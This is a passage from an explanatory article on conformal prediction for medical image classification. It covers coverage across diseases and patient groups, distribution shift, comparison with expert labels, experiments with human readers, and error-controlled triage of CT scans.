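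Part of that difference comes from the discarding step, which makes the sets slightly larger than they need to be. Without it, full conformal prediction reached the mark in 77.6% of runs, hardly more often than the split version. Its main advantage was smaller sets, with a median of 1.8 classes instead of 2.1. The formal guarantee also no longer holds with the fast refitting method, although its results differed negligibly from those of exact refitting in the tests.

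If a clinic had ten labelled cases, its coverage would still depend heavily on which ten they were. In these experiments, coverage varied about as much with full conformal prediction as it did when all the labelled images were used for calibration and none for training. The clinic could therefore expect roughly the spread in the first row of the table, but with a better classifier than it could otherwise have.

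### Moles and melanomas

More calibration data makes average coverage reliable, but coverage can still differ between diseases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, showed this on HAM10K, a public collection of skin-lesion images with seven conditions. They trained five networks, which were right about 78% of the time, and calibrated each one ten times on 500 randomly chosen images. Average coverage matched the target, but coverage was above the target for nevi and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. The article plots these results as curves and gives no coverage figure for melanoma.

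This is the opposite of what a clinic needs, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing a nevus. It happens because the threshold is set from all the calibration scores, and a large share of those come from nevi. In a hypothetical example, if 70% of the lesions are nevi and their sets contain the right class 96% of the time, the other 30% need coverage of only 76% for the average to be 90%.

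Groups of patients can differ in the same way. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would satisfy an overall target of 90%.

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) compared real groups of patients, using 23,254 images from the ISIC 2019 collection, whose patients are mostly white, and 12,209 from the ASAN collection, whose patients are Asian. They trained and calibrated on each collection separately, with a target coverage of only 80%. They report set sizes by age, sex and body site, but coverage only for each collection as a whole.

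One of their other measures does give information about groups. For each class, they measured the share of lesions whose true class was among the two most probable in the set. Those lesions are all covered, so coverage is at least this high. In ISIC the share was between 80% and 100% for every class in each of three age bands, which is reassuring at an 80% target. In ASAN it was roughly 70% to 90%, so some classes may have been below the target. The comparison can't isolate the effect of ethnicity, because the two collections also differ in their image sources and lists of conditions, and ASAN has no data on age or sex.

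### Calibrating each group separately

If a hospital knows which groups matter, it can compute a threshold for each one. The ranking argument then applies within each group, as it does within each class in class-conditional calibration. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) did this for skin colour, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. The photographs were labelled by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They compared ordinary APS and RAPS with versions that use a separate threshold for each skin type.

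To measure inequality, they added up the differences in coverage between all pairs of skin types and divided by the number of types. They did the same for average set size.

| Result at a 90% target | One threshold (APS) | One per skin type (APS) | One threshold (RAPS) | One per skin type (RAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in coverage | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Inequality in set size | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 9.1 |

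Coverage differed little between skin types to begin with. An inequality value of 0.026 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point between a typical pair. At a 50% target, the inequality was larger and the improvement clearer, from 0.059 to 0.045 for APS. At the 90% target, inequality in set size almost tripled in both methods, and skin types 1 and 6 had the largest sets.

Lu and colleagues regard the larger sets as an accurate sign of greater uncertainty. This is reasonable, since malignant conditions were more common among patients with light skin, and skin type 6, the darkest, made up only about 4% of the data, so the network had few examples to learn from. But a patient with very dark skin still gets a longer list of possible diagnoses and perhaps more tests. Calibrating each group separately can equalise how often the sets are right, but a classifier that is less accurate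 for one group will still give that group less useful answers. Some of the extra size may also come from the threshold, which is less reliable for a small group.

The bigger obstacle is the number of labelled cases. Equal coverage by skin type doesn't ensure that melanomas on dark skin get 90% coverage, because high coverage of the common conditions within that group can again offset low coverage of the rare ones. A hospital that wanted the guarantee for every condition on every skin type in Lu's data would need 6 × 114 = 684 thresholds. At the minimum of nine cases each, it would need 6,156 calibration images, and some combinations are so rare that nine cases may not exist. A threshold set from only nine melanomas also has a 23% chance (0.85^9) of covering fewer than 85% of later melanomas. With 200 cases per threshold, the total would be 136,800 images, more than eight times the whole collection.

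Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that much data should use it to improve the classifier instead. Sometimes better training can help rare classes without new data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained the network more often on harder classes, and its accuracy on squamous cell carcinoma in ISIC rose from 44% to 71%. Accuracy on actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, fell from 58% to 51%. Such changes carry no guarantee, so a hospital would still have to check each class's coverage on held-out cases. More recently, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) proposed a calibration method for rare classes in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, citing serious conditions that doctors seldom see as a motivation.

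### No guarantee for one patient

Dividing patients into smaller and smaller groups cannot eventually give every patient a personal guarantee of 90% without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the proof to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). They showed that when predicting a number, such as a blood pressure, any method with such a guarantee would have to return intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states more generally that the method must return trivial sets when the inputs vary continuously.

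Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every individual photograph of a skin lesion, whatever the distribution of the data. In one population, a particular photograph plainly shows a nevus to a dermatologist. A second population is the same, except that photographs almost identical to this one always show a keratosis. In the second population, the method has to include keratosis in the prediction set for this photograph at least 90% of the time. If such photographs are rare enough, the calibration data will almost never contain one, so the method can't distinguish the two populations and has to include keratosis just as often in the first. The same argument applies to every other class.

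The argument applies to every class and nearly every photograph. With four classes, each must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set has at least 3.6 classes on average, even for the clearest image, and a program that ignored the photograph could do as well.

The theorem does not rule out guarantees about groups large enough to appear in the calibration data, or methods that assume something about the distribution. For example, if similar patients have similar chances of each diagnosis, coverage for individuals can approach the target as the amount of data grows. For photographs, it is hard to say what counts as "similar" or how much data this would take.

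Jessica Hullman criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for overlooking this limit. The commentary notes that conventional systems optimise accuracy for a population although every patient is unique, and offers conformal prediction as the solution. A prediction set does use information about the individual patient, which probably explains the confusion.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues make the same mistake. They write that the method gives an uncertainty bound for each patient, and they print a percentage beside each class in the set. In one of their examples, the lesion is a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, but the set lists basal cell carcinoma at 55%, squamous cell carcinoma at 21% and actinic keratosis at 21%, and omits dermatofibroma. The guarantee permits this miss, because an 80% target allows the set to omit the true class in one case in five. A patient who read the list as a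 personal bound would conclude that the growth was almost certainly cancerous or precancerous.

Hullman also criticises sceptics who judge all conformal methods by the simplest one and ignore those with coverage for classes or groups. This criticism could apply to the abstract by Mehrtens and colleagues, which calls conformal predictions unreliable for individual classes and patient attributes. But the body of their article discusses separate calibration, and there they object mainly to the amount of data it requires.

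### Another clinic, or the same clinic with different patients

Mehrtens and colleagues used a second collection, CAMELYON17, to test whether coverage holds at new hospitals. The collection has 50 microscope slides from five clinics, on which experts had marked the tumours. The team cut the slides into small square images, trained networks to recognise tumour tissue on images from three of the clinics, and calibrated on 1,000 images. On new images from the same clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and coverage met the target. Coverage fell below the target on images from the other two clinics, but returned to it when the team recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics.

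Recalibration is therefore a simple remedy if a hospital has 1,000 labelled images of its own, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Where the classifier is less accurate, the new threshold has to be more lenient, so in a two-class task more of the prediction sets contain both classes.

The experiment is also easier than real use. The team took the 1,000 recalibration images from the same collection of slides on which they measured coverage. A slide yields thousands of small images, so the recalibration and test images probably came from the same few patients. A hospital needs the threshold to work for new patients, and for that purpose 1,000 images from ten people are much less useful than 1,000 images from 1,000 people.

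Coverage can fail even if the images look the same as before. Mehrtens and colleagues took the test images from the original three clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour and healthy tissue, and the guarantee failed again. In the invented skin clinic above, coverage was 96% for nevi and 76% for everything else, and the average was 90% because 70% of the lesions were nevi. If a specialist centre used the same system and only 30% of its lesions were nevi, coverage would be 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 76% = 82%, and the quality of the photographs would not reveal the drop.

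This failure is easier to fix than one caused by a change of scanner. If the hospital knows from its records how common each disease is, it can resample or weight the old calibration cases to match, as Mehrtens and colleagues recommend. Class-conditional calibration protects against the failure even if the hospital doesn't know how common each disease is. If every class has 90% coverage, any mix of the classes does too, as long as each disease looks the same at the new hospital.

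The shortfall at a new site can be very large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models that predict chronic kidney disease. Against a target of 90%, their coverage was 97% on data from the original source and between 22% and 25% on MIMIC, a database of hospital records. For two of the models, at least 99% of the sets for MIMIC patients contained a single class, so a doctor would have seen seemingly definite answers, about three quarters of which were wrong. The article recommends treating falling coverage as a warning that a model is outside its valid domain, but coverage can be measured only once the true diagnoses of enough patients are known.

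A hospital with no labels of its own could let the classifier label the new images and calibrate on those guesses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower limit on coverage for this approach. The limit depends on how accurate the classifier was at the original site and how much the images have changed. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, the approach lost less coverage than ordinary calibration but produced larger sets. It would be risky in a case like the kidney models, where most of the guessed labels would be wrong.

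### Calibrating on similar recordings

New patients can differ from earlier ones even in the same hospital, and recordings of brain activity (EEG) vary a great deal from person to person. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tried to deal with this by computing a new threshold for each recording. Their method finds the calibration recordings most similar to the new one in the network's internal representation and gives the closest ones the most weight. They call it personalized, although the similar recordings can come from other people.

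They give a formula for why this might help. Let s(x) be the amount by which coverage for patients of type x differs from the target, and let w(x) be how common that type is at the new site divided by how common it was in the calibration data. If coverage was on target at the old site, then

coverage at the new site − (1 − α) = Cov(w, s),

where the covariance is over patients at the old site. Suppose half of the old patients had 95% coverage and half had 85%. If the second kind makes up 80% of the patients at the new site, then w is 0.4 for the first kind and 1.6 for the second. The covariance is −0.03, so coverage falls from 90% to 87%. Had both kinds had 90% coverage, s would have been zero and no change in the mixture could have done any harm. Making coverage more even across patients is therefore a protection against new populations as well as a matter of fairness. The formula assumes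 that the relation between recording and diagnosis stays the same, which may not be true of a new machine.

The team tested the idea on two public datasets, one with six types of EEG event and the other with normal and abnormal recordings. With a coverage target of 80%, the new method raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points over ordinary split conformal prediction, with only slightly larger sets. Another method, which weights calibration cases by an estimate of w, gave no significant improvement because w is very hard to estimate for such complex data.

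The ordinary method's poor result is puzzling. The team pooled all the short segments of recording, then split them, using 17,003 segments from the first collection for calibration and as many for testing. If the split was random, the calibration and test segments were exchangeable, and the ordinary method should have come within about one percentage point of 80%. Differences between patients can't explain the shortfall, because a random split would have spread each patient's segments over both parts. Either the split wasn't random or something else went wrong, and in both cases the 20-point gain is weak evidence of how the method would do in a clinic.

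A more relevant test would use patients who contributed nothing to the calibration data. Even with the pooled segments, no method reached the target at every level the team tried. The new method reached it at most levels but fell short at 99%, the kind of target a hospital would want for seizures. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the method may not be suitable for safety-critical use.

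## Cervical smears, set size and the people who read the sets

Coverage measures only how often sets contain the correct class, but a doctor also has to read the wrong classes in a set and may order a test because of them. A study of cervical screening compared whole sets with the opinions of several experts, and large online experiments have measured whether people choose better when given prediction sets.

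### Four experts and 438 images

Hagos and colleagues studied 301 Pap smears (samples of cells from the cervix) taken from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. A program picked out up to 24 suspicious regions on each slide, and cytology experts with at least 16 years of experience labelled the small image, or tile, of each region. The team merged the labels into four classes: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality (including cancer) and artefact.

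They trained three networks and combined each one with LAC, APS and RAPS. The test set had 438 tiles from 25 slides, and the same four experts labelled every tile. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To measure coverage, the team treated the majority label as the true class. They also compared each prediction set with the expert set, which contains every label that at least one of the four experts gave the tile.

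These are the results at a 95% target, with ranges across the three networks:

| Result | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the majority label | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
| Average set size (out of 4) | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Listed classes that at least one expert chose | 77–82% | 68–73% | 63–69% |
| Experts' classes that the set contained | 68–72% | 75–77% | 78–79% |
| Exact matches with the expert set | 32–34% | 26–29% | 18–27% |

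The methods with the highest coverage also listed the most classes that no expert had chosen. With RAPS, these made up about a third of the listed classes. The rate of exact matches averaged 33% across all the coverage targets the team tried, from 80% to 95%.

Set size was also an unreliable sign of unfamiliar images. The team gave the networks images of bone marrow cells, for which none of the cervical diagnoses can be right. Only EfficientNet-B0 produced larger sets for them. When the team added random noise to the cervical tiles, only ResNet-50 produced larger sets. A laboratory therefore couldn't take a small set as evidence that the network had been trained on similar images.

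### Why LAC missed its target

LAC's coverage of 89% to 93% is below the 95% target, and it fell further short at lower targets. At 80%, it covered only 68% to 71% of the tiles. Hagos and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. A few unusual slides could have contributed, because each test slide supplied about 18 tiles, so the tiles aren't independent. If they were, chance would rarely move coverage more than about four percentage points from an 80% target with 1,441 calibration tiles and 438 test tiles.

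The mix of classes also differed. High-grade abnormalities made up 3.6% of the calibration tiles but 8.9% of the test tiles, and artefacts rose from 10% to 13%. This change can't fully explain the drop in LAC's coverage, which was 9 to 12 points at the 80% target. It would have lowered coverage by at most 8.3 points, even if the sets had missed every tile in the two classes that became more common and covered every tile in the other two.

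A more likely cause is the way the team divided the tiles. According to the article, no slide appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets. However, the calibration set contains 30% of the non-test tiles in every class, to within one tile: 923 of 3,074 normal tiles, 318 of 1,058 low-grade, 52 of 175 high-grade and 148 of 494 artefacts. Randomly splitting the tiles within each class would produce these proportions, but assigning whole slides to one set or the other would hardly ever do so.

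The counts suggest, but don't prove, that the team split by tile. If it did, many calibration tiles came from the same slides as training tiles, with the same patient and staining. The network would do better on them than on tiles from new women, so the threshold would be too strict for the test slides.

The test tiles may also have been more ambiguous. A tile entered the study if at least two experts agreed on its label, so a tile labelled by four experts could enter even if the other two disagreed, while a tile labelled by only two needed both to agree. Some of the six experts labelled only a small part of the collection, so disputed tiles probably had a better chance of entering the test set than the calibration set.

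APS and RAPS may have hidden the same problem. As the team applied them, both methods include the class that takes the running total past the threshold. The theorem holds without that class, so including it gives the sets extra coverage. At the 80% target, APS covered 86% to 89% of the tiles.

### Agreement with the experts as a test

Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overestimates how well the sets perform. But conformal prediction guarantees only that the set will contain one true label, and the team calibrated it on a single label per tile, so the method was not set up to reproduce a disagreement among four people.

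Even a second panel of equally good experts would often fail the exact-match test. Suppose each expert independently calls a tile normal with probability 0.8 and low-grade with probability 0.2. A panel of four would be split 59% of the time and otherwise unanimous, nearly always for normal. Two such panels would produce the same set of labels only 51% of the time. The match rate of about a third should be judged against a ceiling set by how often two expert panels match, which the study didn't measure.

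The less strict results are harder to dismiss. With APS on the ResNet-18 network, the prediction set had as many classes as there were different expert labels on 93% of the tiles, but the classes matched on only 29%. On about 64% of the tiles, the set had the right number of classes but at least one wrong class. A doctor could learn from such a set that the tile is ambiguous, but would often be given the wrong alternative to consider. Doctors are likely to read a set as a list of plausible diagnoses, so it is fair to test it as one.

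A laboratory that wants sets closer to expert opinion could choose one expert's label at random for each calibration tile and use it as the true class. The ranking argument would then guarantee that the set contains a randomly chosen expert's label at the target rate. Several experts would have to label the calibration tiles, and the sets could still include classes that no expert would choose.

### Smaller sets, and sets that are too small

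Improving the probabilities before calibration can remove unnecessary classes. MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* describes how Divya Shanmugam, John Guttag and colleagues did this in 2025 with test-time augmentation. Their program crops, flips or zooms each image to make several versions, runs the classifier on all of them and combines the results. It learns the best way to combine them from some of the held-out labelled images. On standard image collections, the sets became 10% to 30% smaller with the same coverage guarantee, even though fewer labelled images were left for calibration. If the cervical sets shrank as much, the average APS set would go from 2.1 classes to between 1.5 and 1.9.

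Tuning a method to produce small sets can make them too small. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tested RAPS on CT images of 11 abdominal organs at a 90% target. When they chose the RAPS penalty to minimise average set size, only 10 of the 17,778 test images got a set with more than one class. The network's top answer was right for 93.2% of the images, so the method could meet the 90% target while listing almost no alternatives. A target above 93.2% would have required more alternatives.

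Of those 10 larger sets, only 6 contained the true organ. Octadion and colleagues call this a critical failure on difficult images, though 10 sets are very few to judge from. They propose choosing the penalty that brings coverage closest to the target for every set size, including the worst one. This raised the average set size from 1.00 to 1.09 and overall coverage from 93.2% to 95.7%. There were now 1,156 sets with two or three classes, and 94% of them contained the true organ.

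The improvement seems to come from removing the penalty. In every run that tested the method's sensitivity to its settings, the procedure chose a penalty of zero, which turns RAPS back into APS. The article claims that the 90% probability now applies to every patient, although it says elsewhere that the method is a heuristic without a guarantee for each set size. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so some of the uncertainty may disappear at normal resolution.

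Small sets can also leave out rare classes. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare, in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*. At a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction produced sets that averaged 1.6 species, but coverage was below 50% for 421 species. Calibrating each species separately raised coverage above 50% for every species, but the sets then averaged 780 species.

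Their compromise is to divide each class's predicted probability by how common the class is, and to calibrate on the resulting score. Suppose 70% of a clinic's lesions are nevi and 5% are melanomas, and the classifier gives a lesion 0.80 for nevus and 0.15 for melanoma. The scores are 0.80/0.70 = 1.1 and 0.15/0.05 = 3, so melanoma would enter the set before nevus. For the plants, this score gave an average set size of 2.6 and reduced the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180.

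Whether a larger set matters depends on who reads it. Ding and colleagues simulated one reader who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set and another who picks a class from the set at random. If every set has two classes and coverage is 90%, the first reader is right 90% of the time and the second 45%. With four classes per set and the same coverage, the first reader's accuracy stays the same, but the second's falls to 22.5%. Real readers are probably between the two.

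### Experiments with human readers

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed data from 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Twelve of the photographs had been heavily degraded with blur, snow or frost effects. One group had no help from the classifier. Another saw its top class with a probability, a third saw its top ten classes with probabilities, and the last saw a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target and no probabilities.

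Overall, people were right 66% of the time with prediction sets, 64% with the top ten, 63% with the top class and 41% without help. The differences were larger for some kinds of photograph. A dash marks results that appear only as a graph in the article.

| Photographs | Average set size | No help | Top class | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
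| Normal, hard, larger sets | 52 | – | – | – | 53% |
| Degraded, easy | 17 | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Prediction sets did best where the classifier's first guess was unreliable, and they did worse than the other displays on easy degraded photographs. In the last row, people who read through 91 classes did no better than people with no help. On normal photographs, the set contained the right class in 60% of the cases where people in the prediction-set group answered wrongly.

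The choice of hard photographs favoured the sets. Degrading photographs breaks exchangeability, but the sets for the chosen hard examples still contained the true class 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found coverage nearer 80% in other selections of degraded photographs. They also used only ten photographs for each combination of difficulty and set size. People without help were right more than twice as often in the last row as in the row above it, so the choice of photographs affected accuracy.

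Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found clearer evidence in favour of sets. They randomly assigned 450 people to nine groups of 50. Each group did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group got no help, one saw the classifier's top three classes and one saw a conformal set. The team matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told people what it was, but showed no probabilities.

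People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three classes in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), but they weren't consistently faster. The conformal sets could have helped because they were smaller, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 classes, and because their size indicated how uncertain the classifier was. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the team increased the average set size from 2.5 to 2.8 classes, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% accuracy of people who saw the top three classes.

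This difference in size may also explain why the two experiments differ on how much sets help. Cresswell and colleagues gave people a few classes out of 10 or 20, and the advantage was greatest when the set had one class. Zhang's participants sometimes had to search through dozens of classes. Zhang's team also included probabilities in the competing displays, which would have helped people decide when to trust those displays.

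The classifier alone did better than people with conformal sets on two of Cresswell's three tasks. For emotions, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time. If accuracy were the only aim, it would have been better to let the classifier decide on those two tasks. The sets also didn't help with every kind of object. On classes where the classifier was weak, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. In a clinic, a classifier trained on few examples of a disease could similarly lower a doctor's accuracy on that disease.

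Eleni Straitouri and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2023, in which the person must choose from the set. They search for the target error rate that makes the person most accurate, because a very small set may leave out the right answer and a large one gives the person more chances to choose a wrong one. The original tests used simulated experts, as Cresswell and colleagues point out. Straitouri and Rodriguez later tested people on a task with 16 labels. Zhang and colleagues report that those restricted to the set tended to be more accurate than those free to choose any label, provided the classifier was well calibrated. The restriction is hard to accept in medicine, because a doctor who recognised a melanoma missing from the set would not be allowed to choose that diagnosis.

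Zhang's and Cresswell's participants came from the general public. Cresswell's team chose tasks that needed only fluent English, and they name the lack of experts as a limitation. Doctors would be better at rejecting implausible classes, which could make long sets less harmful. They might also gain less from the sets, because they would already have thought of the likely alternatives. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described two uses for a set: checking that it rules out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, and finding serious conditions that mean a patient should stay in hospital. Both uses concern particular diagnoses, so average accuracy over all classes would be a poor measure of success.

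### The same set can support different decisions

Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set doesn't determine what a rational person should do with it. Given calibrated probabilities, someone with no other information about the case can multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set doesn't include these probabilities, so the reader has to supply them.

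Take the set {nevus, melanoma} with a 90% target. Say that a biopsy costs 1 unit whatever the diagnosis, while waiting costs 10 units if the lesion is a melanoma and nothing if it is a nevus. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of reading a set, and three of them give these results:

- A doctor who knows that nevi are 19 times as common as melanomas might divide the 90% in that ratio. Melanoma then has a probability of 4.5%, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.45. The doctor waits.
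- A doctor who treats the two classes as equally likely expects a cost of 5 from waiting, and orders a biopsy.
- A doctor who wants to limit the worst outcome compares 10 with 1, and also orders a biopsy.

The coverage guarantee doesn't determine which of them is right. To decide that, the clinic would need to know how often past patients with this particular set had melanoma. If the answer were 6%, waiting would have an expected loss of 0.6 and would be the better choice on average. At 15% the expected loss would be 1.5, and a biopsy would be better. A clinic with enough records could calculate this probability and display it beside the set, but the doctor would then no longer be relying on the set alone.

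Doctors may also know things that the classifier doesn't, such as that a mole has grown quickly. Even a calibrated probability can then be wrong for the individual patient, because it averages over moles that look the same in a photograph, whether or not they have grown. A prediction set has the same limitation. Hullman and colleagues add that scoring experiments by accuracy misses part of the problem, because it treats an unnecessary biopsy and an overlooked melanoma as equal mistakes.

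The strongest case for sets concerns the doctor who wants to limit the worst outcome. Under the rule from Kiyani and colleagues' 2025 result, this doctor treats the classes in the set as the only possibilities and chooses the action whose worst result among them is least bad. If the set contains the true class for 90% of patients, the outcome will be no worse than that result for at least 90% of patients. No other rule based on the set alone can guarantee a better limit for every distribution of patients that fits the coverage. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable for diagnosis and treatment.

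However, if melanoma appears in the sets of most harmless moles, most patients with harmless moles will have a biopsy. The rule also does not trigger a biopsy when melanoma is missing from the set, even though the guarantee allows one set in ten to omit the true class.

Hullman and colleagues concede that people may not use probabilities ideally either, and that a short list can save a busy doctor from considering every possible disease. A set with a well-calibrated probability beside each class might combine the advantages of sets and probabilities, but neither Zhang's nor Cresswell's experiment tested this.

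## Triage of medical scans with a bound on the errors acted upon

A clinic can avoid reading long prediction sets by acting only on those with a single class and passing every other case to a doctor. The Stockholm study used its sets this way, and 22% of ordinary biopsies went to a pathologist. Mehrtens and colleagues cite it among several publications that they say misuse conformal prediction. They object that the coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the single-class sets.

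Their example has two classes and a 90% target. Two very different classifiers can both meet it:

| Share of all cases | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| One class, correct | 80% | 0% |
| Both classes | 10% | 90% |
| One class, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Errors among single-class sets | 11% | 100% |

In a two-class task, the last row follows from the others, because every miss is either an empty set or a wrong single answer:

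error rate among single-class sets = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-class sets.

With three or more classes, some misses fall in larger sets, so the formula gives only an upper limit. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier papers had used several formulas for this rate. The one closest to correct used the target error rate instead of the true miss rate, which is accurate only when the calibration set is large.

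Results on real data can come close to those of classifier B. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) covers the prediction of preterm birth from recordings of electrical activity in the uterus. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes and only 27.3% contained one. If coverage was exactly 90%, the single answers were wrong 37% of the time (10/27.3).

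Single-class sets are usually more accurate than that. In the skin-lesion experiment by Mehrtens and colleagues, the coverage of these sets was above the target. The team attributes this to the network's confidence, since it tends to be right when it is confident, and notes that a clinic could use that confidence directly.

### Controlling the errors among accepted cases

Selective classification does this. The classifier answers only when its top probability reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise leaves the case to a human. C. K. Chow worked out the theory in 1957 and 1970, and showed that such a threshold is the best rule if the probabilities are correct. Since a network's probabilities often aren't, a hospital has to find λ from labelled calibration cases. The aim is a threshold for which

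P(top class is wrong | top probability ≥ λ) ≤ α.

Here α limits the errors among accepted cases only. The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold above the limit. The hospital proceeds as follows:

1. Choose α, δ and a list of candidate thresholds, say with α = 3% and δ = 5%.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the calibration cases it accepts, n, and the errors among them, k.
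3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the largest rate p at which k or fewer errors in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, try the next threshold down. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The numbers below are invented:

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Passes a 3% limit? |
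|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% | yes |
| 0.97 | 210 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.2% | yes |
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | yes |
| 0.90 | 400 | 7 | 1.8% | 3.3% | no |
| 0.85 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% | after a failure |

The hospital would use the 0.95 threshold. With a 2% limit, it could use none of these thresholds, even though the observed error rate is below 2% for all of them. When there are no errors among n accepted cases, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), so a threshold needs at least 99 accepted cases to meet a 3% limit, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%.

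The threshold of 0.85 has a bound below 3%, but the hospital can't use it because it tested many thresholds. Each test adds to the chance of a mistake, as with weekly monitoring tests. In 20 independent tests of thresholds that were all slightly too lenient, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests on overlapping groups of cases aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

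One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each uses 0.25% instead of 5%, and the bound for 3 errors in 300 cases rises from 2.6% to 3.9%. If the program instead tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5%. The program can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

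Mehrtens and colleagues found that the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they rejected more images, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer calibration cases to count. On the CAMELYON17 tumour images, rejecting more than 40% didn't help further unless there were far more than 1,000 calibration images.

### Head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to head CT scans so that radiologists can read the most urgent ones first. A neural network estimates the probability that each slice of a scan shows an abnormality, such as a haemorrhage or a tumour, and a second step combines these probabilities into one score for the exam. Patients with scores above an upper threshold go into the high-risk group, those with scores below a lower threshold go into the low-risk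 group, and the rest are labelled "uncertain".

The user sets a target for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-risk patients who have an abnormality, and another for the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of low-risk patients who don't. To find the upper threshold, the program starts at the strictest value and moves down while the confidence bound stays within the limit. It finds the lower threshold the same way, starting from the other end.

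The team used two collections of consecutive exams from the hospital. For the larger, with 9,122 exams, a program extracted the labels from radiology reports and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. For the smaller, with 827 exams, a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience examined every scan. The team calibrated on 3,000 exams from the larger collection and tested on the remaining exams from both collections.

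They compared three ways of computing the exam score with a rule that a neuroradiologist had designed by hand. That rule calls a scan high-risk if at least three slices reach a probability of 0.9, and low-risk if at most one slice is above 0.6. These are the results with targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV:

| Method | Larger: PPV | Larger: NPV | Larger: uncertain | Smaller: PPV | Smaller: NPV | Smaller: uncertain |
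|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed rule | 70% | 96% | 14% | 92% | 94% | 17% |
| Isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| Simple threshold | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |

The hand-designed rule's PPV was 92% in one collection and 70% in the other, and recalibration is meant to prevent such differences. On the larger collection, all three calibrated versions met the PPV target, but two narrowly missed the NPV target. The article nevertheless claims success at every setting. Its printed formula computes the confidence bound from the size of the whole calibration set, not the number of accepted scans. If the code does the same, the bound is too low, especially for the small high-risk group.

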